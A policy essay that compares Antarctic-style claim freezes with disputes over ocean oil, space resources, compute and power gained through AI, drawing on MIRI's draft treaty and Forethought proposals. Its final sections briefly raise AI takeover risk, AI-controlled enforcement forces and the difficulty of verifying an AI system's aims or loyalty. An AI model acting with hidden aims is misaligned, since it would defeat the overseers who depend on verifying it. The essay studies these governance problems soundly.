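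The policy's main practical result was a joint search for oil. On 14 March 2005, the state oil companies of China, the Philippines and Vietnam agreed to survey 142,886 square kilometres of the South China Sea and share the cost of the seismic work equally. The companies declared in a recital that signing the agreement "shall not undermine the basic position held by the Government of each Party". This protected each government's position from the effect of signing, but it was much vaguer than Article IV about later conduct. The companies extracted no oil and did not renew the agreement when it expired on 30 June 2008.

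A group of Philippine legislators had already asked the Supreme Court in May 2008 to strike down the Joint Marine Seismic Undertaking, because the constitution requires the state to keep full control over exploration for the country's natural resources. The court declared the agreement void in January 2023 by twelve votes to two, according to the Philippine Supreme Court's *SC Declares Unconstitutional the Joint Marine Seismic Undertaking* (2023).

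The government asked the judges to reconsider and pointed to the recital as proof that the survey did not affect Philippine ownership. In *G.R. No. 182734*, the court's ruling on that request, Gaerlan (2023) answered that by relying on the recital, the government had accepted that the survey covered waters the Philippines claimed, and that the constitution applied in those waters. The judges also objected that the Philippine company had shared information about possible oil deposits with foreign companies.

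A without-prejudice clause can be acceptable to foreign ministries and still fail domestically. The clause preserves a national claim, so if domestic law treats the claimed area as national property, the government may be unable to share it. Antarctic claimants could have faced the same problem, but under the treaty they had to admit scientists rather than foreign oil companies.

### Why nobody froze the Arctic

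Since the 1970s, scholars, campaigners and politicians have repeatedly suggested an Arctic version of the Antarctic system. Interest revived as the summer sea ice shrank and again after a Russian expedition planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole in August 2007. In October 2008 the European Parliament called for negotiations on a treaty to protect the Arctic, inspired by the Antarctic Treaty and its environmental protocol, though it acknowledged that people live in the Arctic.

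In May 2008, the five states with coasts on the Arctic Ocean (Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States) met at Ilulissat in Greenland and declared that the law of the sea was sufficient and that the region needed no comprehensive new legal regime.

Their position is easy to understand, because the Antarctic freeze suspended a dispute over land and the Arctic has almost no disputed land. The best-known exception was Hans Island, a bare rock between Canada and Greenland, which Canada and Denmark agreed to divide in 2022. An Antarctic-style treaty would also have required the coastal states to put in doubt their recognised rights over the sea and seabed near their shores. Australia had refused internationalisation in 1948 for a similar reason, even though its Antarctic title was far weaker than, say, Russia's title to Siberia.

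The Arctic was also in use. About four million people live there, including Indigenous peoples with rights of their own. Alaska's largest oilfield had been producing since 1977, and Soviet and American nuclear submarines patrolled under the ice. An Arctic treaty modelled on the 1959 Antarctic Treaty would have meant closing bases and perhaps wells, whereas the parties in Antarctica mostly promised not to start new activities.

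Governments have accepted something closer to the Antarctic approach in the high seas around the North Pole, where no state controls fishing. In 2018 nine countries and the European Union agreed to keep commercial fishing fleets out for at least sixteen years while scientists study the fish. Nobody was fishing there yet, so no country had to give up an existing catch.

### What lasting suspensions have in common

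The table sets the agreements beside the Antarctic Treaty. There is no Arctic row, because governments never agreed to suspend claims there.

| Agreement | Acts that cannot support a claim | Balance of power | What parties were extracting | How long it lasted | Why it survived or ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | All acts in the area while it is in force | Two superpowers without claims; seven claimants | Fish and krill; no minerals | Since 1961 | Activity earns no title, and mining is banned |
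| Falklands formula | Only acts that carry out joint agreements | Britain holds the islands | Fish | From 1989; still in use in 2016 | It asks little of either side |
| Falklands oil declaration | The same, but with the area in dispute | Britain holds the islands | Nothing; exploration only | 1995–2007, idle from 2000 | Argentina objected to British licensing |
| Timor Sea treaty of 2006 | Acts resulting from the treaty | Australia far stronger | Gas in the joint area; oil in Australian-licensed fields nearby | 2007–17, out of a planned fifty years | Timor-Leste lost trust and had a right to leave |
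| South China Sea survey | No clear rule beyond the signing itself | China far stronger | Nothing; survey data only | 2005–08 | It expired; a court later declared it void |

The wording of the clause cannot explain these differences. The Antarctic Treaty, the oil declaration and the 2006 Timor Sea treaty all provide, in nearly the same words, that conduct has no legal value, but only the Antarctic Treaty is still in force.

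The clause's scope matters more, and only Article IV covers all activity in the disputed area. The Falklands oil declaration did not make clear whether it covered licensing, the most important activity. The Timor Sea treaty let Australia continue licensing in waters where Timor-Leste could not press a claim. In both cases, one side kept using the disputed area in ways the other considered unfair.

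This is closely related to who loses by waiting. In Antarctica no claimant loses much, because its rivals cannot mine either. Argentina watched Britain license oil exploration, and Timor-Leste had put its boundary claim aside for half the revenue of a gas field that produced nothing. Both eventually decided they preferred an open dispute to a suspended one. The Madrid formula has avoided this problem because the parties promised so little under it. Argentina keeps its full freedom to protest, so it gains nothing by ending the formula.

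Agreements that set aside contested claims can last even when valuable resources are at stake. The Bayu-Undan field produced billions of dollars under a provisional agreement, while the Falklands declaration failed before anyone had found a field worth developing. The important difference seems to be that Australia and Timor-Leste had agreed how to divide Bayu-Undan's revenue, whereas Britain and Argentina had not agreed who could license most of the disputed sea. These agreements can also last between states of unequal power, as the Falklands formula has, even though only one of the two states holds the islands.

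Ease of exit probably affected the timing more than the outcome. Argentina ended the oil declaration with a single note, but only after almost seven years of deadlock. Timor-Leste waited nearly four years after it gained the right to leave. The Antarctic Treaty's slow withdrawal procedure might have kept either country in longer, but it would not have removed their reasons for leaving.

These cases are too few to establish a general rule. The two Falklands agreements involve the same governments and share a clause, so they are not independent tests. No other case shares all of Antarctica's conditions, so this comparison cannot show which of those conditions are necessary. Lesser-known agreements might change these conclusions.

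The failures in the Timor Sea and of the Falklands oil declaration show that Article IV's wording does not guarantee a lasting freeze, and either failure would be enough to show this. There is less evidence that a broad clause is enough to make a freeze last when the parties lose equally by waiting, because Antarctica is still the only example.

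## Could claims to resources in space be suspended before anyone can take them?

The freezes in the Timor Sea and around the Falklands ran into trouble because one side could license or pump oil while the other waited. In space, governments could agree on rules before anyone has that advantage, because nobody has yet mined the Moon or an asteroid commercially.

Governments have already agreed not to claim territory in space. What remains open is who may take things from it.

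### How a temporary lead could become permanent

In *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, the philosopher William MacAskill gives two reasons to care about how resources in space are claimed. First, a country or company that was briefly ahead in technology could turn its lead into lasting superiority by seizing unowned resources in the solar system, which would let it outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Second, almost all the resources that people will ever use lie beyond the solar system, so how they are first divided could matter for a very long time.

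The first argument rests on how much energy the Sun gives off. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius (d) of about 150 million kilometres. Earth catches what falls on a disc with a radius (r) of 6,371 kilometres. The sphere's area is 4πd² and the disc's is πr², so the Sun's total output is 4(d/r)², or about 2.2 billion, times Earth's share. MacAskill rounds this to a billionfold.

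Fast growth might make a lead permanent, though a large supply of energy alone would not. Suppose machines in space could build more machines from asteroid material, so that a company's capacity doubled every year, and resources went to whoever used them first. If two companies grew at this rate and one started a year earlier, it would always be twice as large as the other and would hold two-thirds of the resources once all were taken. With a five-year head start, it would be 32 times as large and would hold 97 per cent.

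No such machines exist yet, and rivals would probably fight back. A November 2026 Forethought podcast with the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how they might do so, for example by jamming signals or attacking launch sites. A leader in AI might also dominate Earth before it had built much industry in space, and rules about asteroids would then come too late. The argument is strongest if AI makes industry in space grow quickly while several powers on Earth are still competing.

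### Article II and Article IV

The diplomats who wrote the first rules for space had Antarctica in mind. Padden reports that in 1962 a United Nations legal subcommittee called the Antarctic Treaty an "excellent precedent". The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967 and now has 118 parties (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*).

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, printed in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, bars states from appropriating outer space or anything in it by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Article II is closer to a settlement than to a freeze like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, because it decides that no state is sovereign.

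Governments could go this far because none of them had a claim to give up. The Soviet Union had landed its emblem on the Moon in 1959 without claiming any of it, and the United States later stressed that planting the Apollo flag did not give it possession of the Moon. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit stays over one point on the ground. Other governments rejected the claims, which never took effect.

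| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier claims to territory | Preserved | None existed |
| New claims to territory | Barred while the treaty is in force | Barred |
| Taking resources | No rule; later agreements cover fish and minerals | No explicit rule |
| Military activity | No measures of a military nature | No bases or weapons tests on the Moon or other bodies; conventional weapons allowed in orbit |
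| Checking on others | Voting members may inspect at any time | Visits to stations on the Moon and other bodies, with notice and on a basis of reciprocity |
| Leaving | More than four years, and only after an amendment has stalled | One year's notice |

The Outer Space Treaty is stricter than the Antarctic Treaty on sovereignty but weaker on almost everything else. For example, it allows countries to visit each other's stations on the Moon on a basis of "reciprocity", which could mean that a country without a station there has no right to visit.

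### Who owns what a company digs up

Article II does not mention ice or metal removed from the Moon. On one reading, mining is like fishing on the high seas, where no state owns the water but a crew owns its catch. On the opposing reading, mining is appropriation by "use", since a company that digs up an entire small asteroid has taken the celestial body itself. Past practice slightly favours the fishing analogy, because the United States and the Soviet Union both kept the rocks they brought back from the Moon and nobody seriously disputed their ownership. But those were scientific samples totalling less than half a tonne, so they are weak evidence about industrial-scale mining.

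Several countries have written the fishing analogy into law. A US act of 2015 lets American citizens and companies own and sell what they extract, while stating that the United States does not thereby claim any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017 to attract foreign space companies, and Japan followed in 2021 for companies that hold a government permit. The United Arab Emirates protects the rights of any company with headquarters or a subsidiary there, according to *Space governance*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

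These laws protect a company only against people under the same government's authority. An American court could stop an American rival from taking a company's ice, but it could not order a Chinese crew out of the crater the ice came from. The laws also give no title to ice still in the ground, so a company can secure a deposit only by getting there and digging. This rewards speed, much as the law of occupation once did in Antarctica.

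In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries backed the fishing analogy by signing the Artemis Accords, which affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" (NASA, 2020). The Accords are a political commitment, not a treaty, and apply to the work of civil space agencies. NASA (2026) counted 76 signatories by 28 September. Russia and China have not signed, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Support from 76 governments makes this reading of Article II harder to dismiss, but they cannot impose it on the other parties to the Outer Space Treaty.

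The Accords also leave out sunlight, the resource on which MacAskill's argument depends. They cover the Moon, Mars, comets, asteroids and a few nearby orbits, but no other orbits in the solar system, according to *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law*. A company that placed huge solar collectors in orbit around the Sun would be outside their scope. Article II would stop any state from owning the orbit, but collecting the sunlight is arguably "use" of space, which the treaty allows.

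### Why the Moon Agreement failed

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to close this gap before anyone began mining. Under a clause that resembles Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, placing people, stations or equipment on the Moon "shall not create a right of ownership" over the surface or what lies beneath it. The agreement also bars states, companies and individuals from owning resources still in the ground, and its rules also cover the other bodies of the solar system.

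The 1979 Moon Agreement goes beyond Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty by declaring the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promised to set up an international system for mining when mining was "about to become feasible". That system would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

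No country with a major space programme of its own has ratified the Moon Agreement, according to Padden. He calls the common heritage clause its most controversial part and probably the main reason it failed, and thinks the ban on company ownership may have contributed. When UN members later discussed how space could benefit all countries, industrialised states refused any automatic transfer of resources. Saudi Arabia, one of the agreement's few parties, signed the Artemis Accords in 2022 and left the Moon Agreement in January 2024.

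The Moon Agreement had the same defect as the American plan to internationalise Antarctica in 1948. It asked countries that might one day mine the Moon to promise to share the proceeds before anyone had written the terms. The countries that favoured this arrangement could not reach the Moon. The agreement also postponed the difficult negotiation over terms until mining was nearly possible. By then, governments would know which of them stood to gain, and those in the lead would have the least reason to compromise.

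### Bans, triggers and a clause about other stars

MacAskill wants to delay large-scale mining and settlement rather than decide now who should own what. He suggests, as ideas for further study, that governments could ban the ownership or use of certain types or quantities of space resources, or require international approval before anyone claimed or used them. The rules could be temporary, and could take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had grown to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

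Unlike Article IV, most of these proposals limit activity. A ban on using asteroid metal, for example, would stop a company from mining. A clause closer to Article IV would let companies mine, but their work would earn them no priority at a site and no larger share when governments later agreed on rules. Governments might sign such a clause readily because they would give up little. But it would let a company keep everything it had already extracted.

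The economic trigger depends heavily on what counts as the space economy. The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year, so the 1 per cent threshold is a little over $1 trillion. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion, together roughly a third of the threshold. Nearly all of this money pays for satellites, launches and services for people on Earth. If it counted, communications satellites might meet the trigger before anyone had mined anything in space.

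The trigger might come too late if only industry beyond Earth's orbit counted towards it. An industry that has reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's economy needs fewer than seven doublings to match it. If the industry doubled every six months while Earth's economy stood still, governments would have a little over three years to put the rules into effect.

A trigger based on an intelligence explosion would probably come earlier but would be harder to observe. The first signs might appear inside a few AI companies, which could have reasons not to disclose them, and governments could disagree about whether the explosion had begun. Governments would need to agree in advance on who decides this and on what evidence.

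MacAskill also suggests that any new space law or treaty make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. A milder version would allow such travel if inspectors could verify that its purpose was scientific. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance. 80,000 Hours gives a reason: governments care little about gains in the distant future, so they might give them up to show goodwill. But it concedes that such questions may not be easier in practice.

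The clause is easy to accept because it restricts nothing that anyone can do today, but for the same reason it might not hold once travel becomes possible. A single breach could also be permanent, since it might be impossible to catch a fast probe after launch. The exception for science would be hard to police, as Russia's surveys off Antarctica suggest, because the same probe could study a planet and prepare to use it.

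Finally, MacAskill recommends that new rules lapse unless governments renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a set amount of computation. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started after five years. He thinks the interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The drawback of a fixed expiry date is that companies would know exactly when to have their equipment in place. Even though the Antarctic Treaty has no end date, claimants already spend money to protect themselves in case it ends.

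### How far the Antarctic conditions hold

Suspending claims would be easier in some ways in space than it was in Antarctica in 1959. No government would have to explain to its voters why it was giving up national territory, and no company would have to close a working mine. Countries can also monitor one another's launches, because missile-warning satellites can detect the heat of any large rocket.

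Neither the United States nor China can be sure of winning the race to return people to the Moon. In May 2026 the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan judged that China was ahead. China and Russia are also planning a lunar station with 17 partner nations for 2035, according to the consultancy AlixPartners (2026). Some Americans fear what would follow if China won. Damage's *China Hawks in Space* quotes the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon, who told a US congressman that China could then block American access to the Moon and to all of space. Each side fears coming second, so each has a reason to want rules that protect the country that does.

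The American lead in launch works against an agreement. The rocket company SpaceX has launched more than 80 per cent of the mass sent to orbit each year since 2023, according to its share prospectus, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026). The Forethought podcast discusses why the American share of launch capacity could reach about 99 per cent once Starship, the company's largest rocket, is in regular service. In 1959 each superpower had reason to fear that the other would close off part of Antarctica. A country with nearly all the world's launch capacity would have less to fear from an open race. It might still accept limits in space as part of a wider bargain with China, a possibility also discussed on the podcast.

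Private companies also make space different from Antarctica. Governments run nearly all the stations in Antarctica, but SpaceX and Blue Origin are investing heavily in their own giant rockets (The Aerospace Corporation, 2026). The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its companies and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Barentine and Venkatesan think the US government is deferring to the companies on this duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a government loses bargaining power when it depends on so few suppliers. To suspend claims in space, the US government would have to restrain the company that launches its military satellites.

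Antarctica's slow pace of change is the hardest condition to reproduce in space. Rare inspections have been enough in Antarctica because a station looks much the same from one decade to the next. An industry that builds its own machines from asteroid material could double in size between inspections. Counting launches would no longer show its size, because most of its mass would have come from asteroids, not Earth.

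Governments may also have less time to act than the distance of the asteroids suggests. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects that companies could build much of the computing capacity of the 2030s in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful (Leicht, in *escape velocity*). He points out that governments can tax, regulate or shut down a data centre on their own soil, so limits on compute would be harder to enforce in orbit. The plans are not yet economic. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that they depend on low launch prices that Starship has yet to deliver, and that in March 2026 SpaceX was already scheduling launches well into 2028 and 2029. If prices do fall, companies with large investments in orbit could be lobbying against new rules by the early 2030s.

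### A mine at the lunar south pole

Suppose an American company finds ice in a dark crater near the Moon's south pole, beside a ridge that is sunlit for most of the year. It puts excavators in the crater and solar panels on the ridge. Dust kicked up by a landing rocket can damage equipment far away, because there is no air to slow it down. The company therefore asks everyone else to stay at least two kilometres from the centre of its site, which closes off about 12.6 square kilometres.

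The company owns its machines and, under American law, the ice it has extracted, but nobody owns the crater. The Artemis Accords call an area like this a safety zone and require its size to be reasonable and based on accepted engineering principles. The zone must end when the work ends, and the country responsible must respect free access to all areas of the Moon. A purely commercial mine might not have to meet these conditions, since the Accords apply to civil space agencies and those acting on their behalf.

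Suppose China wants to land a rover inside the zone. It has not signed the Accords, so it never promised to respect safety zones, and the Outer Space Treaty gives it free access to the whole Moon. But the treaty also requires it to show "due regard" for the interests of others, and to consult them first if it expects its landing to cause harmful interference. The treaty does not specify what happens if the two sides fail to agree. China could land anyway and risk an accident and a diplomatic crisis, or go somewhere else. It would lose little by going elsewhere if there were many equally good sites. But few places on the Moon have both ice and nearly constant sunlight, and Barentine and Venkatesan expect the first arrivals to take the best ones.

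Even after twenty years of mining, the United States would have no sovereignty over the crater, and the company would have no title to it. The zone would still count as temporary, because the Accords let it last as long as the work does. Anyone could enter the crater once the company left, but the accessible ice might be gone. Padden likewise concludes that space law in general prevents formal claims but not exclusive control in practice. Unlike the hut on Deception Island, the mine would keep its full value even if everyone agreed that it proved nothing about ownership.

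The zone has a legitimate purpose, since a rival landing next to the excavators could wreck them. But its two kilometres also keep competitors away from the ice, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether one kilometre would have been enough to protect the machines. The Accords require a country to explain the basis for its zone to any signatory that asks, but not to China, which has not signed them.

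To deal with this problem, rules would have to limit control directly. Governments could let independent engineers set the size of safety zones, require the first company on a ridge to leave room for a second, or cap how much ice anyone may extract before a wider agreement. The Moon Agreement already does part of this by limiting a station to the area it needs and forbidding it to block other parties' access. A company would have much less reason to resist such rules now than after spending billions of dollars on the site.

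## Could claims to compute, or to power gained through AI, be suspended?

Claims to compute would be harder to suspend than claims to a lunar mine, because using compute adds to the advantage that people are competing for. A company can use its data centres to train an AI system, then use that system to help design and program a better one. Governments could agree, as they did for Antarctic stations, that this work would not strengthen anyone's legal claim, but the company's lead would keep growing.

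Compute also already has owners, and they are using it. No government had to close a station to join the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, but a freeze on compute with any practical effect would interrupt services people use every day.

### Three questions about any claim

The comparison with the Antarctic Treaty, rather than any published AI proposal, suggests three questions to ask before trying to suspend a claim. Is there a list of claimants, and a date that separates old acts from new ones? Can the disputed thing be left unused until the dispute is settled? Would using it during the suspension change who would win afterwards?

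| Claim | List and baseline date? | Can it lie idle? | Does use change who would win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic land | Seven claims, two reserved positions, 23 June 1961 | Yes | Slightly, through stations on the best sites |
| Ice on the Moon | No claims yet; any date before mining begins | Yes | Yes, once mining begins |
| Compute | Owners known, but no agreed list of claimants | Only at great cost | Yes |
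| Power gained through AI | None | No | Yes, perhaps decisively |

Nobody disputes who bought a particular chip, but a dispute over limiting or sharing compute could involve the companies that own data centres, the governments that host them, the countries that make the chips and the countries that have almost none. Any baseline date for a freeze would favour whoever was ahead on that day.

Idle compute also loses value, unlike Antarctic land, which was no less useful in 1971 than in 1961. AI chips usually have a useful life of only a few years, so a suspension of the five or ten years Escudero proposed for Antarctica could outlast the hardware in dispute.

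Power gained through AI does worst on all three questions. A lead in AI gives its holder influence even without any action, because rivals have to allow for what the holder could do. Governments also have no agreed measure of such a lead that they could record on a baseline date.

### Rules for chips that leave ownership alone

Most proposals for compute would limit activity without addressing claims. One detailed example is a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would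 lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely, which might take decades.

The draft uses two units. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of these steps. An H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, about 990 trillion steps a second at a standard level of precision. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

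| What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registered and kept in monitored facilities |

Post-training means further training of a model after its main training. The draft also uses the term for any training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers have released many of these models publicly, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but they might stop large modifications.

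The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Lower precision can double a chip's speed, but a realistic training run uses only about half its capacity, so the two effects cancel out. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, or two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model but could not practically reach the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach it in less than three hours.

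The draft's limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times what the draft would allow. By 2025, about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026.

The draft explicitly leaves chips in private hands. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, as long as inspectors monitored their use. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. This is almost the reverse of Article IV, since the draft restricts what owners may do with their chips but leaves their legal title unchanged. The draft has more in common with the Antarctic rules on military activity, fishing and mining.

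Even so, the draft would protect some existing advantages. A company that trained a large model before the agreement could keep running it, while a newcomer could not train an equally large one. Newcomers could use the publicly released models, which would reduce this inequality. It would still resemble the inequality between Australia, which kept its Antarctic claim, and Malaysia, which could not make one.

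Scher and colleagues list precedents for almost every article of their draft. They include the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the START and INF treaties on American and Soviet missiles, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The Antarctic Treaty is not among them, and the Outer Space Treaty appears only as a precedent for how parties can amend or leave an agreement.

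*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the export of sensitive technology. All five deal with what states may make, keep or sell, and none suspends a dispute over ownership.

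Arms control is a natural model for people who mainly fear what AI might do, but it is less helpful for deciding who should benefit from AI or control it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A baseline date for compute would face the same objection.

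### Why limiting chips is not enough

Capping the size of training runs would not keep everyone's position fixed, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start, which is above the scale that GPT-4 was the first to pass. The draft therefore also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

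Part of the draft's reasoning is already dated. It concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running AI systems could speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that if it could, governments would also need to control the everyday use of AI systems, which is harder to monitor. By November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was proposing legal limits on how fast AI systems may help build their successors. A rule that let companies run existing models freely might now leave much of the race in place.

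The draft has stricter rules on withdrawal than the Antarctic Treaty. A country leaving the MIRI agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. In principle, this would prevent the kind of head start that countries with Antarctic stations would have if the Antarctic Treaty ended. But a government that wanted to leave in order to race would have a strong reason to refuse, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

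### A promise that a lead earns no credit

The nearest counterpart to Article IV(2) for power gained through AI would be a promise by the parties that no lead in AI gained while the agreement was in force could give anyone a larger vote or share at the eventual settlement. This clause is an extrapolation from the Antarctic text, and neither the MIRI draft nor MacAskill's plan for an international AI project contains it.

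Suppose the United States and China promised in 2027 that later AI progress would not affect how they divided votes in a settlement to be negotiated ten years later. If American AI were two years ahead by then, the United States could not use that lead to argue for a larger share. China would have less reason to rush, since falling behind would not reduce its share. The promise would remove one motive for racing, much as Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removed the motive for building huts to support territorial claims. Other motives, such as profit and military advantage, would remain.

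The analogy breaks down because a dispute over AI would probably be settled by negotiation rather than in court. Judges can disregard evidence that Article IV excludes from a legal argument, but a country's strength affects negotiations even if nobody mentions it. The American delegates in this example could keep their promise exactly and still get better terms, because the other delegates would know what the United States could do if the talks failed.

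Governments could reduce this problem by writing down each party's vote and minimum share at the start, so that a party that later took the lead would have less to influence. But that would settle part of the dispute in advance. Article IV could leave open how much of Antarctica belonged to anyone, but a promise of "no larger share" means little without an agreed share to compare against.

The clause would help most when one side's lead was large enough to sway a negotiation but too small to let that side ignore it. The clause alone would offer almost nothing against a decisive strategic advantage.

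### MacAskill's international project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes a plan to stop any one country from gaining such a lead. Several governments would develop AGI together through an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the satellite project that began under interim agreements. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

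The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. The project would own the models it produced.

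Votes would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. A further 10 per cent would go to countries that did not attack members or train powerful models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no vote.

An American majority could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to meet the first condition alone. It would still need five other founders to agree to meet the second. But the draft treaty attached to the plan mentions only the two-thirds vote, so under that text the United States might be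 able to make even major decisions alone.

The arrangement would be provisional, and members would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The draft contains no rule on whether advantages gained by then would count in those talks. The United States would enter them with most of the votes and with half of the project's computing capacity on its soil.

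A no-credit clause could fill this gap by stating that the interim shares would not affect the final ones. It might also make the project less attractive to American leaders. Forethought presents the plan to them as a way to "entrench" their country's dominance in AI, but under the clause that dominance could not count when the final shares were set. China could join but would not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Chinese leaders might see the plan much as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan.

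### What could hold the leader to a promise

A government that became confident it could dominate everyone else would have a strong reason to break its word, and sanctions or a damaged reputation would no longer deter it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers this problem for agreements to share future resources. The mechanisms it discusses could also support a no-credit promise.

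Under balanced growth, the parties would expand in proportion to one another, in steps small enough that each could detect and respond to the other's cheating. A simple model shows why the size of the steps matters. Suppose a year of cooperation is worth c to a government, a year after cooperation has broken down is worth p, and cheating brings a one-time gain of d. If the government values next year at a fraction δ of this year, it does better by cooperating as long as δ is at least (d − c)/(d − p). With c = 3, p = 1 and d = 5, the threshold is 0.5, so even a government that valued next year half as much as this year would cooperate. If cheating brought 101, the threshold would be 0.98. If cheating brought permanent dominance worth more each year than cooperation, even a perfectly patient government would cheat, because it would have no later punishment to fear.

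Balanced growth therefore depends on AI improving gradually and in the open, which it may not do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or roughly two years of normal progress in a single step. A government could make such a discovery in secret. Chips are easier to monitor. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

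Inspection would have to be far closer than in Antarctica, and states may not allow it. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under a convention that had no inspections, and that defectors eventually exposed the programme. They also note that Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 after halting inspections. The MIRI draft is weak here because short-notice inspections of suspected sites need the consent of every member of its governing council. The council would begin with only the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own soil, whereas any Consultative Party can inspect alone in Antarctica. The draft relies instead on constant monitoring of declared data centres, whistleblowers and each country's own intelligence services.

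Rivals could also threaten each other's AI projects directly. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) called their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hatz explains that each side would know the other could attack its essential AI infrastructure, which might deter both from trying to dominate. Forethought notes that the two sides might agree to stay vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972.

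This threat would be dangerous to carry out, because the country attacked might treat the strike as the start of a war. It would also be a poor way to enforce a rule about votes, because a government might risk war to stop a rival from gaining control over everyone but would be unlikely to do so to stop it from claiming another five per cent at a conference. The threat would be weaker still if the rival had already trained its model and stored copies elsewhere.

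The MIRI draft would write such threats into the treaty. As a last resort, parties could sabotage, seize or destroy facilities used to develop superintelligence, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. The governing council would review each attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

The parties could also jointly build a force to enforce their agreement. Forethought imagines a military force, controlled by AI systems that both sides had helped design, that is strong enough to punish whoever broke the agreement. Earlier ideas for a world police force faced the problem that any force strong enough to be useful would be worth capturing. AI systems might avoid this if both sides could check the systems' aims and neither could tamper with them.

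Nobody can yet give that assurance. Scher and colleagues point out that developers cannot reliably explain why a model made a choice or predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations. A government would be giving military power to a system whose loyalty neither side could confirm. Forethought also acknowledges that leaders might find such an enforcer too strange and untested to accept. Each country could instead give its own AI system the power to punish it for cheating, but the rival would struggle to verify what that system was really built to do.

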